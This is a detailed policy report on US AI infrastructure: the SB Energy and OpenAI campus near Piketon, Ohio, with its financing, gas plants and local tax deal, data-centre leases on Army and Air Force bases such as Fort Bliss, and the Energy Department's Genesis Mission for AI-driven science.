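SB Energy's customers provide the servers and processors, according to Quartr, a financial data service, so OpenAI or whoever finances its equipment, rather than SB Energy, will own the most expensive part of the campus. OpenAI has accepted an unusual restriction: it cannot install another maker's chips there, because Nvidia has an exclusive position.

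### Nvidia's guarantee

On the day of the lease, The Wall Street Journal reported the terms of Nvidia's support. According to Deutscher's summary of that report, Nvidia agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes the space. If SB Energy then had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would pay the difference, up to $105 billion.

SB Energy confirmed the ceiling in its share prospectus two weeks later, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, or nine of the 17 buildings. Nvidia can choose to cover the other eight. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor.

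The ceiling works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. Brookfield's estimates for Paducah imply a similar amount for construction and power supply together. If costs at Piketon are comparable, Nvidia is guaranteeing most or all of what SB Energy will spend on the first nine buildings. A guarantee that large suggests that lenders are not confident OpenAI will stay for 20 years.

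SB Energy acknowledged in its prospectus that it had no data centre in operation, and its working assets in June 2026 were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). Yet it told federal officials that it had a "proven execution track record" in building and operating gigawatt-scale data centres and power plants. The company lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $139 million.

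The companies also own parts of one another, and Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank, one of its largest investors, were investing $1 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI has since received rights to buy SB Energy shares, worth $5.5 billion. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and has promised to buy $1.5 billion of SB Energy shares, although fnnews (2026) reports that it will do so only when the public offering is complete.

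Because of these ties, the same event could hurt all four companies. If demand for AI fell sharply, OpenAI would be less able to pay its rent, an empty data centre would sell for less, and Nvidia would owe the most under its guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. The guarantee is still useful to the public because it puts the first large loss on Nvidia's shareholders.

### How much of the campus is on federal land

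In April 2026 the Department of Energy said in *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) that SB Energy would build the data centre "on leased land" at the department's Portsmouth site. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) had also described the land as federally owned.

In its *FAST 41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help from the federal permitting council, SB Energy instead places the whole ten-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the federal site. The company asks for no help with Energy Department permits. By August, its applications to Ohio's environmental agency covered just over 1,000 acres of private land, which it already held options to buy, according to Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026). This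 figure is probably smaller because the company had filed few applications by then.

Salley found that SB Energy says in its prospectus it expects to build a substantial majority of the buildings off Energy Department property. If that means at least two-thirds, no more than five of the 17 buildings would be on federal land, and the permitting request leaves open the possibility that none would be. NVIDIA describes the campus as "spanning private and federal land", but neither the companies nor the department has published a map that settles how many buildings would be on each. As of late August, the department had not signed a lease.

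SB Energy has good reasons to prefer private land, because it can buy the land outright, borrow against it and avoid the long federal clean-up. Being near the old plant is still useful because the plant left behind strong grid connections. OpenAI expects the existing grid to supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts.

The campus is therefore better described as federally sponsored than federally hosted. Any lease conditions would apply only to buildings on the department's land, so OpenAI could avoid them by moving the work to a building across the boundary. Negotiating directly with OpenAI would be simpler for the government.

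The project is on private land but still requires federal review. SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers in May for a permit to affect streams and wetlands, and acknowledged that the project does not qualify for an abbreviated environmental review. It is also consulting the wildlife service about protected bats. These reviews could delay the campus or change its layout, but they give the government no authority over AI models.

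### The gas plants

The gas plants would cost $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, or about $3,600 per kilowatt. Developers were quoting roughly $2,000 to $2,500 for large American gas plants in 2025, so this is expensive even after allowing for rising turbine prices. The $33.3 billion may include pipelines or other works. The $4.2 billion for transmission adds about $420 per kilowatt of the campus's planned demand.

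Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the gas plants. SB Energy does not expect to own or operate them, and says a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing them. SB Energy told the permitting council that the Commerce Department had "awarded funding" for the plants, but its later prospectus said nobody had yet financed, built or contracted for them. The $33.3 billion is therefore better treated as a commitment than as money already received.

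Federal ownership would give the government a much stronger position than a lease of a few parcels. The campus cannot reach full size without the gas plants, so conditions in the power contract could apply to every building, whoever owned the land. The department has said the project will support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but the announced terms reserve no computing capacity for it.

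Ownership also brings risk. If OpenAI left, the plants would lose their main customer, and Nvidia's guarantee covers only the data centres. Japan would have supplied the capital. Under the 2025 memorandum, the two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered a set amount, after which the United States takes 90 per cent. A failure would cost Japan its investment and the United States its expected profits. The plants could still sell electricity to the regional grid, which is short of power.

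The known proposals do not yet add up to 9.2 gigawatts. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to build a 1.77-gigawatt plant on about 776 acres, and the siting board has scheduled a public hearing on it for 10 December 2026, according to O'Connell in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. A second proposed plant would have up to five gigawatts. Even if both count towards the 9.2, which is unclear, no known proposal covers the remaining 2.4 gigawatts or so.

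By May, analysts saw "more potential pitfalls than promise" in the plan, according to *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026). One difficulty is fuel, because 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants running at full power and typical efficiency would burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet a day, around 1.5 per cent of American gas consumption. Brent Nelson of Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, warns that gas plants serving data centres may face supply restrictions when winter demand peaks, according to *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders* (Jolyen). He suggests smaller grid connections combined with large batteries. Batteries could not replace nine gigawatts of generation through a cold week, though his approach may suit an ordinary campus.

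Turbines are the other difficulty. On 10 November SoftBank reported a $3.7 billion writedown, partly on advance payments for power equipment at projects including Ohio. Lee's *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount* reports that the group's finance chief announced a "thorough reassessment" of purchasing. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, nearly 50 per cent above its estimated needs, so it could have dropped almost a third and still had enough for Ohio. However, Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* reports that SoftBank cancelled its remaining reservations with its supplier, GE Vernova. Unless SoftBank also has firm orders, it may have to join a queue that now stretches into the early 2030s.

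SoftBank denies that it defaulted on any order and says it had reserved the equipment in case of shortages. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy research firm Noreva, partly supports that account, saying developers practically had to overbook to get early deliveries. Construction of the Ohio plants is still due to start in early 2027, when it should become clear whether SoftBank has the turbines.

### What Pike County would give up and receive

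Under the deal proposed in Pike County's (2026) term sheet, each data centre would be exempt from property tax on its building for 15 years, and SB Energy would make several kinds of payment in return.

| Payment | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early payments in place of property tax | $120 million by September 2029 | Due once the two sides sign a binding agreement, even if no building is running |
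| Annual payments in place of property tax | $1.38 billion over time | About $5.4 million a year for 15 years for each working building; the total assumes 17 |
| Capital payments | $300 million | $100 million each when buildings 1, 3 and 5 obtain construction finance, if a new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax |
| Minimum sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years | Still under negotiation; assumes 17 buildings |
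| County's own project costs | Up to $6 million | $2 million after signing, the rest as the county spends it |

The headline total is $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion, but only about $122 million would be due regardless of how much SB Energy builds. If construction stopped after the nine buildings that Nvidia has guaranteed, the payments in place of property tax would fall from $1.5 billion to about $850 million.

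The county has not published an estimate of the property tax it would give up. If the tax were 1.5 per cent of a building's market value each year, SB Energy's proposed payment of $5.4 million would equal the tax on a building worth $360 million. A 472-megawatt data centre would cost more than $5 billion before any chips are installed, based on the Columbia Business School figures. Much of that pays for cooling and electrical equipment, which an assessor may not count as part of the building. But even if only a fifth of that cost were taxable, the normal tax would be about $16 million a year, nearly three times the proposed payment.

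The $300 million is less generous than it looks because it depends on a second tax exemption. It equals Ohio's 5.75 per cent state sales tax on about $5.2 billion of construction materials, and 17 buildings would probably need considerably more materials than that. Most of the lost sales tax would be the state's, so Ohio would in effect be paying for much of the county's benefit.

The deal could still be good for the county alone. At full size, the annual property payments would be $92 million, about $3,400 for each of the county's roughly 27,000 residents, and most of the alternatives would bring in far less. SB Energy also estimates 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of about $110,000. The county should focus on making conditional payments firm. It has some bargaining power because SB Energy has already secured local land and signed a tenant.

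The commissioners have not always been clear about which commitments are firm. Tackett (2026) reports in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* that their lawyer, John Oberle, told a public meeting on 24 November that the package included a guaranteed minimum of $150 million a year in sales tax. But the term sheet gives a range of $100 million to $150 million at full size, with the conditions still unresolved.

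### Public money behind a private campus

SB Energy says it does not expect federal financing for the data centres. The published terms support this, but they do not show that the project as a whole involves no public money.

The power plants depend on part of the $550 billion that the US government obtained from Japan in trade negotiations. Japanese public institutions are to provide or guarantee much of that sum, so Japanese taxpayers bear part of the risk. The United States gave up some tariff revenue in exchange and could have directed the investment elsewhere. If it owns the plants, their value will depend heavily on one private tenant.

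Ohio and Pike County would contribute through tax exemptions, which cost their budgets as much as grants of the same size. Federal land is a minor contribution by comparison, because little of the campus may use it. The department would pay for the Portsmouth clean-up even without a data centre, so that cost should count as a subsidy only if the department speeds up or changes the work to suit SB Energy.

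### Residents' objections

The commissioners voted on the term sheet hours after negotiators finished it at 1:30 in the morning. The presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the full document for the first time, according to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026). He presented this as openness, because the public had received the document just as quickly. But the commissioners had no time to study the terms, which were worth billions of dollars, before approving them. The vote did not bind the county, and any final agreement must come back to the board.

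At the meeting six days later, residents spoke for hours about their land, health and homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). Many of their concerns come from the uranium plant's history of radioactive and chemical contamination. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the plant who leads a local safety group, argued that the board could still protect residents before it signs anything binding. Oberle agreed that "nothing has been decided", but told the meeting to expect "short-term pain for long-term gain". With most of the buildings moved to private land, builders should disturb less contaminated federal ground. The neighbouring parcels may also be contaminated, however, and the county could require independent soil and water tests before construction.

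OpenAI says the data centres will recirculate their cooling water and, once the cooling systems are filled, use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. It promises to publish the expected figure when the design is final. This assurance covers the data centres, but gas plants can also use a great deal of cooling water, depending on their design.

OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay the full cost of grid upgrades and new transmission lines, in keeping with the industry's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But the first 800 megawatts will come mainly from the existing grid, possibly years before the large gas plants open, and extra demand can raise electricity prices across the region even if SB Energy pays for every new line. The Department of Energy (2026) says that excess generation will go to the grid and help lower prices. As at Paducah, though, there will be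 little excess once all the buildings are in full use.

The transmission lines have also drawn objections from outside the county. AEP Ohio has written to landowners in neighbouring Ross County about a possible 765-kilovolt line, and farmers there worry that the utility could force them to give up land. AEP says it has not chosen a route and will hold public meetings before it does.

OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million for local projects. The combined $80 million is less than one year of the county's proposed property payments. OpenAI has also promised annual reports on hiring, water and energy. Days before the March announcement, a group of rural residents filed a petition for a statewide vote on a constitutional ban on very large data centres. If passed, the ban could block the later buildings even if Pike County signs.

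## Data centres on US military bases

The US Army and Air Force have offered land for data centres on 19 bases since October 2025. They use enhanced use leases, under which a private company rents under-used military land and pays in cash or in kind. The Army has provisionally chosen developers for Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and it wants its rent in computing capacity. If the Army uses the computers on its land, it has more reason than the Energy Department to set strict conditions, but it also has more to lose by evicting a tenant that breaks them.

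### The enhanced use lease

10 U.S.C. 2667 allows the military services to lease out land that they control but do not need for the time being. It excludes "excess" property, which an agency no longer needs at all and normally has to give up.

By default, a lease lasts no more than five years and the service can revoke it at any time, which would deter developers from building a data centre. The secretary of the service can waive both rules if they find that doing so promotes national defence or the public interest, and the services have offered leases of 25 and 50 years. They are less willing to give up the right to end a lease. In its latest offer, the Army generally rejects financing that restricts its termination rights and refuses to let developers pledge its land as security, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). Lenders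 would have to rely on the buildings and the customers' contracts, which could lose most of their value if the Army ended the lease.

The tenant must normally pay at least fair market value, whereas one of the Energy Department's statutes allows a lower rent. The tenant can pay in kind, for example with repairs or new buildings at any base, electricity (with priority for keeping bases running when the grid fails) or services related to the activity on the leased land, which presumably include computing capacity.

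A military service has good reasons to prefer payment in kind to cash rent. Cash rent goes into a Treasury account, from which the service can spend only what Congress appropriates, and at least half is reserved for the base that earned it, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Payment in kind avoids that account, and new buildings that a tenant provides as rent also bypass the usual rules on congressional approval of military construction. Another section of the U.S. Code still requires the services to report to Congress any lease worth more than $750,000 a year.

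The lease cannot commit the military to paying more than $500,000 a year. If a service wants more computing than its rent covers, it will need a separate purchase contract.

### What the two services have offered

In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases for private AI data centres. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) called for projects of more than 100 megawatts and at least $500 million in capital expenditure. The Air Force sought rent in cash and first refusal on electricity from any power plant on the site, but did not promise to buy computing. According to WMAL, bidders also had to show that they had completed major AI projects. SB Energy would not have met that requirement at Piketon. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* puts the total at roughly 3,100 acres,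 about 2,000 of them at Edwards, a flight-testing base in the California desert.

The Air Force planned to choose developers by 12 January 2026, but the process took longer. No company bid for land at Arnold, in Tennessee, by the 29 May deadline (Miller, *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*). The Air Force appears not to have named a developer for the other four bases. In April it offered even more land, about 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska (Jamison, 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*).

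The Army chose companies faster than the Energy Department, which took eight to ten months to do so at Paducah and Savannah River. Bids for the Army's first four bases were due on 23 February 2026, and it made its choices on 26 March. It picked Carlyle, an investment firm, for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data centre company owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The Army chose no company for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg, and it offered land at both again in November.

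| Offer | Bases | Land | Main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Robins | About 3,100 acres | 50 years; cash rent | No bids at Arnold; no known developer elsewhere |
| Army, January 2026 | Bliss, Dugway, Bragg, Hood | About 2,585 acres at Bliss and Dugway | 50 years; rent in cash or in kind | Carlyle and CyrusOne chosen conditionally; no known signed lease |
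| Air Force, April 2026 | Clear, Eielson, Elmendorf-Richardson | About 4,700 acres | One or more data centres on 12 parcels | No known developer |
| Army, November 2026 | Blue Grass, Bragg, Hood, Lewis-McChord, McCoy, Pine Bluff, Rucker, Sierra, Tooele | Varies by base | 25 years, with possible renewal; backup power required | Bids due 18 January 2027 |

The November offer is mainly for power plants. The Army would prefer proposals that include a data centre, but it will not consider a data centre alone. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* links the change to the country's need for electricity and to political resistance to data centres. It describes the results of the 2025 offers as mixed, because developers seemed wary of federal lease restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when they could find comparable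 private land. That would explain the lack of bids at Arnold. But bases may become more attractive as local opposition makes private sites harder to find, especially bases where exclusive federal jurisdiction limits state and local regulation.

### The terms at Fort Bliss

Fort Bliss is the best documented of these projects, although its lease is still under negotiation. Carlyle would finance, build and run the data centre, then remove it and restore the land when the lease ends. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) required a project that could succeed without Army money, so Carlyle, its lenders and its customers would bear most of the financial loss if it failed.

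The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing running by late 2027 and expects the complex to need three gigawatts of electricity by 2029, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). El Paso Electric, the local utility, has only about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. At Paducah's cost per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $170 billion, more than a third of the $477 billion Carlyle manages. The project would need outside lenders and at least one very large customer.

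The 2029 date looks unrealistic. As of April, officials had not decided whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would generate the power. They thought large gas turbines were the most likely source, but the wait for new ones stretches into the early 2030s. By mid-October the Army had released little information about the project, according to ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*.

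Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, while the Army would have a more secure portion. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the Army would receive this portion instead of cash rent. The Army has not published the size of its share or said who would own the chips in it.

The legal minimum rent would buy very little computing. At $100,000 an acre, the land would be worth $138 million, and a 7 per cent annual return would be just under $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so the rent would pay for just over one megawatt, or perhaps eight of Nvidia's standard racks. Even if the land were worth ten times as much, the rent would cover only about 11 megawatts. To get a useful share of the campus, the Army must persuade Carlyle to pay far more than the land is worth. Speed is its best argument, as it is at Paducah.

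The Army would do better to take payment as a fixed share of the site's capacity, with Carlyle obliged to renew the equipment, than as a fixed set of machines, because the site would probably go through about ten generations of chips over 50 years.

The public terms do not settle how Carlyle's staff and customers would enter the site. On its own bases, the Air Force will try to move the perimeter fence so that a data centre has a separate entrance, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. Where it cannot, builders and operators will have to meet the base's security requirements. The government may also keep the right to inspect tenants on federal land, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

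The Fort Bliss site is next to the perimeter, so moving the fence should be fairly easy. But moving it would undercut one of the Army's main arguments for the project. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands the base, says a base is a good place for military servers because they need protection. If the Army moves the fence, Carlyle will have to provide much of that protection itself. If the fence stays where it is, thousands of construction workers will have to pass through base security.

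### When the landlord is also a customer

The services differ in how much they want to use these data centres. The Air Force says its sites will mainly serve commercial customers, and any unit that wants computing must negotiate for it separately. Army officials have talked about using computing at Fort Bliss for drone warfare, targeting and soldiers' pay records. But the Army's November offer requires backup power as part of the rent and does not commit the Army to buying electricity or computing.

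Backup power is probably the easier benefit to secure. Under the November terms, a developer must be able to start supplying the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days, though the Army prefers up to 90. The developer must also build the connections and test the system at least once a year. A large base typically needs tens of megawatts, so a gigawatt-scale plant could supply it with a few per cent of its output. The Army can check that the backup works by switching the base over to the plant.

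Secure computing is harder to obtain on these terms. The Army's first choice is physically isolated data centres built for Top Secret work, but few private companies need such buildings. A developer would have to spend heavily in the hope of winning government contracts later. The Army could help by becoming an anchor tenant, but this would require a separate contract.

If the Army does move important systems to Fort Bliss, it will find it harder to enforce the lease, because Carlyle would know that the Army couldn't evict it without first moving them elsewhere. A commercial failure could also leave the Army's portion with no one to pay for its power, cooling and staff. The Army could reduce both risks by keeping copies of its systems at other sites and reserving a right to take over its portion in an emergency, but it needs to settle this before it signs the lease.

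The loss of training land is a smaller problem, at least at Fort Bliss, where the site covers about two square miles of a base larger than Rhode Island. The Army chose land at the edge of the base, next to civilian neighbours, because it was concerned that a data centre deeper inside could interfere with training and testing.

### Objections from El Paso and Congress

In a letter to the Army Secretary on 21 May 2026, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, asked the Army to slow down and reconsider the location (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). She objected to a site next to homes and doubted that such a large base had no suitable alternative. She also pointed out that the Army had not finished its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments, even though it describes the data centre as strategically important. The Army may be right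 about training, but it should publish a comparison of the possible sites so that others can judge its choice.

Escobar's complaint about the timetable is even stronger, because the Army cannot learn much about the effects of a three-gigawatt power supply before anyone has decided what that supply will be. The Army planned to begin its environmental review almost as soon as it signed a term sheet and finish by the end of 2026. Officials were still describing the energy and water plans as too preliminary to discuss in detail.

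Many residents worry most about water. At a public meeting, one asked whether the supply would last as long as her mortgage, KWBU (2026) reported. The Army's solicitation rates El Paso's water risk as "extremely high", and the base's wells draw on the aquifer that is the city's main source of water. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, replied that the data centre would be "water neutral", but the city's water utility said it had no details of how this would be achieved. MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers* reports that the lease would let the developer build its own water supply, which the Army says would avoid straining public systems. A separate supply would not help, however, if it drew on the same aquifer.

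The Army's November terms are better on this point, requiring developers to avoid drawing on aquifers, use non-potable water for their processes and be at least water neutral. Fort Bliss is not one of the nine bases in that offer, so El Paso will benefit only if the Army puts similar conditions in Carlyle's lease.

Officials have also promised that the project will not affect residents' water or electricity bills. They promised this before deciding who would supply the power, and Escobar has asked for commitments that the public can enforce. Air pollution is also a concern. ProPublica reports that the power plants for two nearby data centres, Meta's in El Paso and Oracle's in New Mexico, could emit up to 10 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A three-gigawatt gas plant at Fort Bliss would emit about the same amount if it ran constantly.

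Opposition extends beyond El Paso. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that Veterans for Public Lands asked for a nationwide pause in data centre construction on public land shortly before the Army's November offer. The Army now requires bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond. This should expose some problems earlier, but it leaves much of the work of winning consent to companies with a financial interest in going ahead.

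El Paso might gain some tax revenue. State and local governments cannot tax the federal land, but the leasing statute lets them tax the tenant's interest in it. The Texas Tribune reports that the data centre's buildings could therefore be subject to property tax, depending partly on whether Carlyle or the Army owns them.

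## The Genesis Mission: AI research led by US national laboratories

The Genesis Mission is the US government's main programme for applying AI to scientific research. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department has much more control over this work than over the campuses it hopes to host at Paducah and Savannah River, because it owns the laboratories, picks the research problems and funds the teams. But it has far too little money to build the largest machines, so it has turned to chip companies and private investors. The first company to help pay for a machine gets about half of the computing time.

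### What the executive order requires

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The mission's central task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would give researchers a single secure way to use the laboratories' supercomputers, rented cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories. The Energy Secretary runs the platform, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

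Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research, leads the programme. He told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that when a scientist asks a question, the platform's software should reserve supercomputer time, wait for the results, analyse them and start an experiment, whose results would feed into the next round. Gil said the laboratories already had workflows like this, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

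The programme's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. The goal comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), not from the order. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that Gil applies it to all American research and development, which he puts at $1 trillion a year. Companies fund about three-quarters of that, so the department can affect most of it only indirectly, by producing tools and methods that companies choose to adopt.

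Research productivity also has no agreed measure. The department was still working out how to measure success at the end of 2025, and a year later Gil and two laboratory directors declined to judge the programme by any single result. Judging a programme this broad by a range of results is reasonable, but unless the department soon sets a measure and a baseline, nobody will be able to say in 2035 whether it has met the goal.

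The order also set deadlines for the first year.

| Due | Task | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges | The list existed by March, when the department invited bids |
| 22 February | Identify available computing, storage and networks | No known public inventory |
| 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets securely | Hundreds of datasets prepared; no known public plan |
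| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories and production sites | No known public review |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Platform unveiled by November; date unclear |
| 24 November | Send the president a first annual report | Gil's office published an anniversary report, which may be a different document |

Most of these tasks produce documents for other officials, and nobody has to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department met the deadlines. The most important task is demonstrating the platform. In February 2026 Gil was preparing to show an early version later that year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). By late November the department had unveiled it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more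 funding*. The order told the Energy Secretary only to "seek to" demonstrate the platform if funds were available, so even a late demonstration would have complied.

Preparing the data is slow. Gil told FedScoop that a dataset on a website is not necessarily ready for AI, and that the laboratories still have a huge amount to do. They also need to upgrade many scientific instruments before software can use them to run experiments.

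The order's security rules are stricter than those in Trump's order on data centre permits. The platform must meet federal standards on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. The department must vet outside users, and anyone outside government who uses the data, models or computers must follow privacy and export-control law. Gil says his teams use AI to attack their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. He also told Congress that the one failure he could foresee was moving too slowly. Vetting thousands of researchers takes time, so the department will often have to choose between the required security and the speed Gil wants.

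### Challenges, awards and partners

The department organises the research around national challenges in fields such as fusion, critical minerals and chip design. It began with 26 challenges and had 33 by the first anniversary, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). In March 2026 it offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to these challenges, as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

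The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and has chosen 297 projects, fewer than 6 per cent. It announced the first 278 on 22 July. Of these, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Although companies lead few projects, 157 take part, mostly in projects led by other institutions, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

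Most awards are small. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to design and test a way of using AI in its research, according to UW–Madison (2026), which won five of these awards. Successful teams can then apply for Phase II. In October the department gave 12 Phase II projects a total of $159 million over three years, an average of about $13 million each. The largest award announced so far, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply.

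According to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*, the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II is 17 December 2026, less than five months after the department announced their awards. Many teams will have few results by then, so the department risks choosing the larger Phase II projects based on proposals, even though a first phase is meant to provide results to judge them by.

The October projects, listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), give a good idea of the research:

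- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer model of its fusion demonstration machine and use it to plan the machine's operation.
- The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that researchers can train models to help design crops and microbes.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop AI that can design and run particle accelerators. An accelerator can have up to a million control variables, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*.
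- Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. It hopes to cut parts of the design process from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

The department is also planning a fellowship for 100 doctoral students, who would train in AI alongside their own science. They would spend one summer at a national laboratory and another at a company. The department wants them to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven, and has set aside an initial $20 million.

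Technology companies contribute chips, cloud computing and access to their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. A consortium of partners grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 in November. The public laboratories get tools they could not afford at normal prices. In return, the companies work with some of the country's best scientists on problems that show where their models fail, and they may win customers who keep paying after the free credits run out.

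### Who owns the results

The order requires the Energy Secretary to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, but it sets no deadline and does not specify who will own inventions. MeriTalk reports that, in practice, teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them.

This is close to normal practice for federally funded research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, non-profits and small companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government receives a free licence to use the inventions for its own purposes, and in limited circumstances it can require the owner to license them to others. The rules are stricter for large companies. The Energy Department owns the inventions they make under its awards unless it waives that right, which it often does when the company shares the cost.

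A company can also sign a cooperative research agreement with a laboratory, which the order specifically encourages. Each side usually owns what its own staff invent. The company can choose an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field, and can keep the resulting data confidential for up to five years.

The government's licence only partly addresses the concern in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the public gets too little in return. For example, a weapons laboratory could use a new alloy without paying royalties, but the public would still pay the patent owner's price for products that contain it.

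AI complicates these rules because American courts accept only human beings as inventors. If software designs and runs an experiment with little human input, it may be impossible to patent the result, leaving no patent for the team to own or the government to license. The order calls for a policy on innovations from "AI-directed experiments", which seems meant to address this problem.

The second difficulty is that companies usually protect model weights as trade secrets, so a government licence to use patents does not give officials a copy of the model. If a partner trains its commercial model further on federal data about materials, the contract will determine whether the laboratory can keep the improved version and whether the company can sell it. The order calls for standard agreements on data use and model sharing, which could be worth more to the public than its patent rights. The department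 should at least insist on keeping a working copy of any model that a company improves with federal data.

Gil has said that some Genesis models will have open weights, which anyone can download, and that the department will classify others. Open weights would largely solve the problem of public access, but foreign competitors could download them too, which is awkward for a programme that its leaders justify partly by competition with China.

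### The new supercomputers

The department already owns three of the world's fastest supercomputers: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. It built them mainly for simulation, which needs very precise arithmetic. AI models can use much less precise arithmetic, which chips can do far faster. The department has therefore ordered machines better suited to AI, several of them before the Genesis executive order.

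| Machine and laboratory | AI chips | Suppliers | Who pays | Companies' share of use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 from AMD | AMD, HPE | Energy Department and AMD | About half | Open since November |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD; number not announced | AMD, HPE | Part of a $1 billion deal that includes Lux | None announced | Due in 2028 |
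| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | Public-private partnership; split unclear | None announced | Due in 2026; no known opening |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | Mostly private investors, on current plans | Not settled | No date |
| Doudna, Berkeley | Nvidia; number not announced | Dell, Nvidia | Energy Department | None announced | Due in late 2026 |

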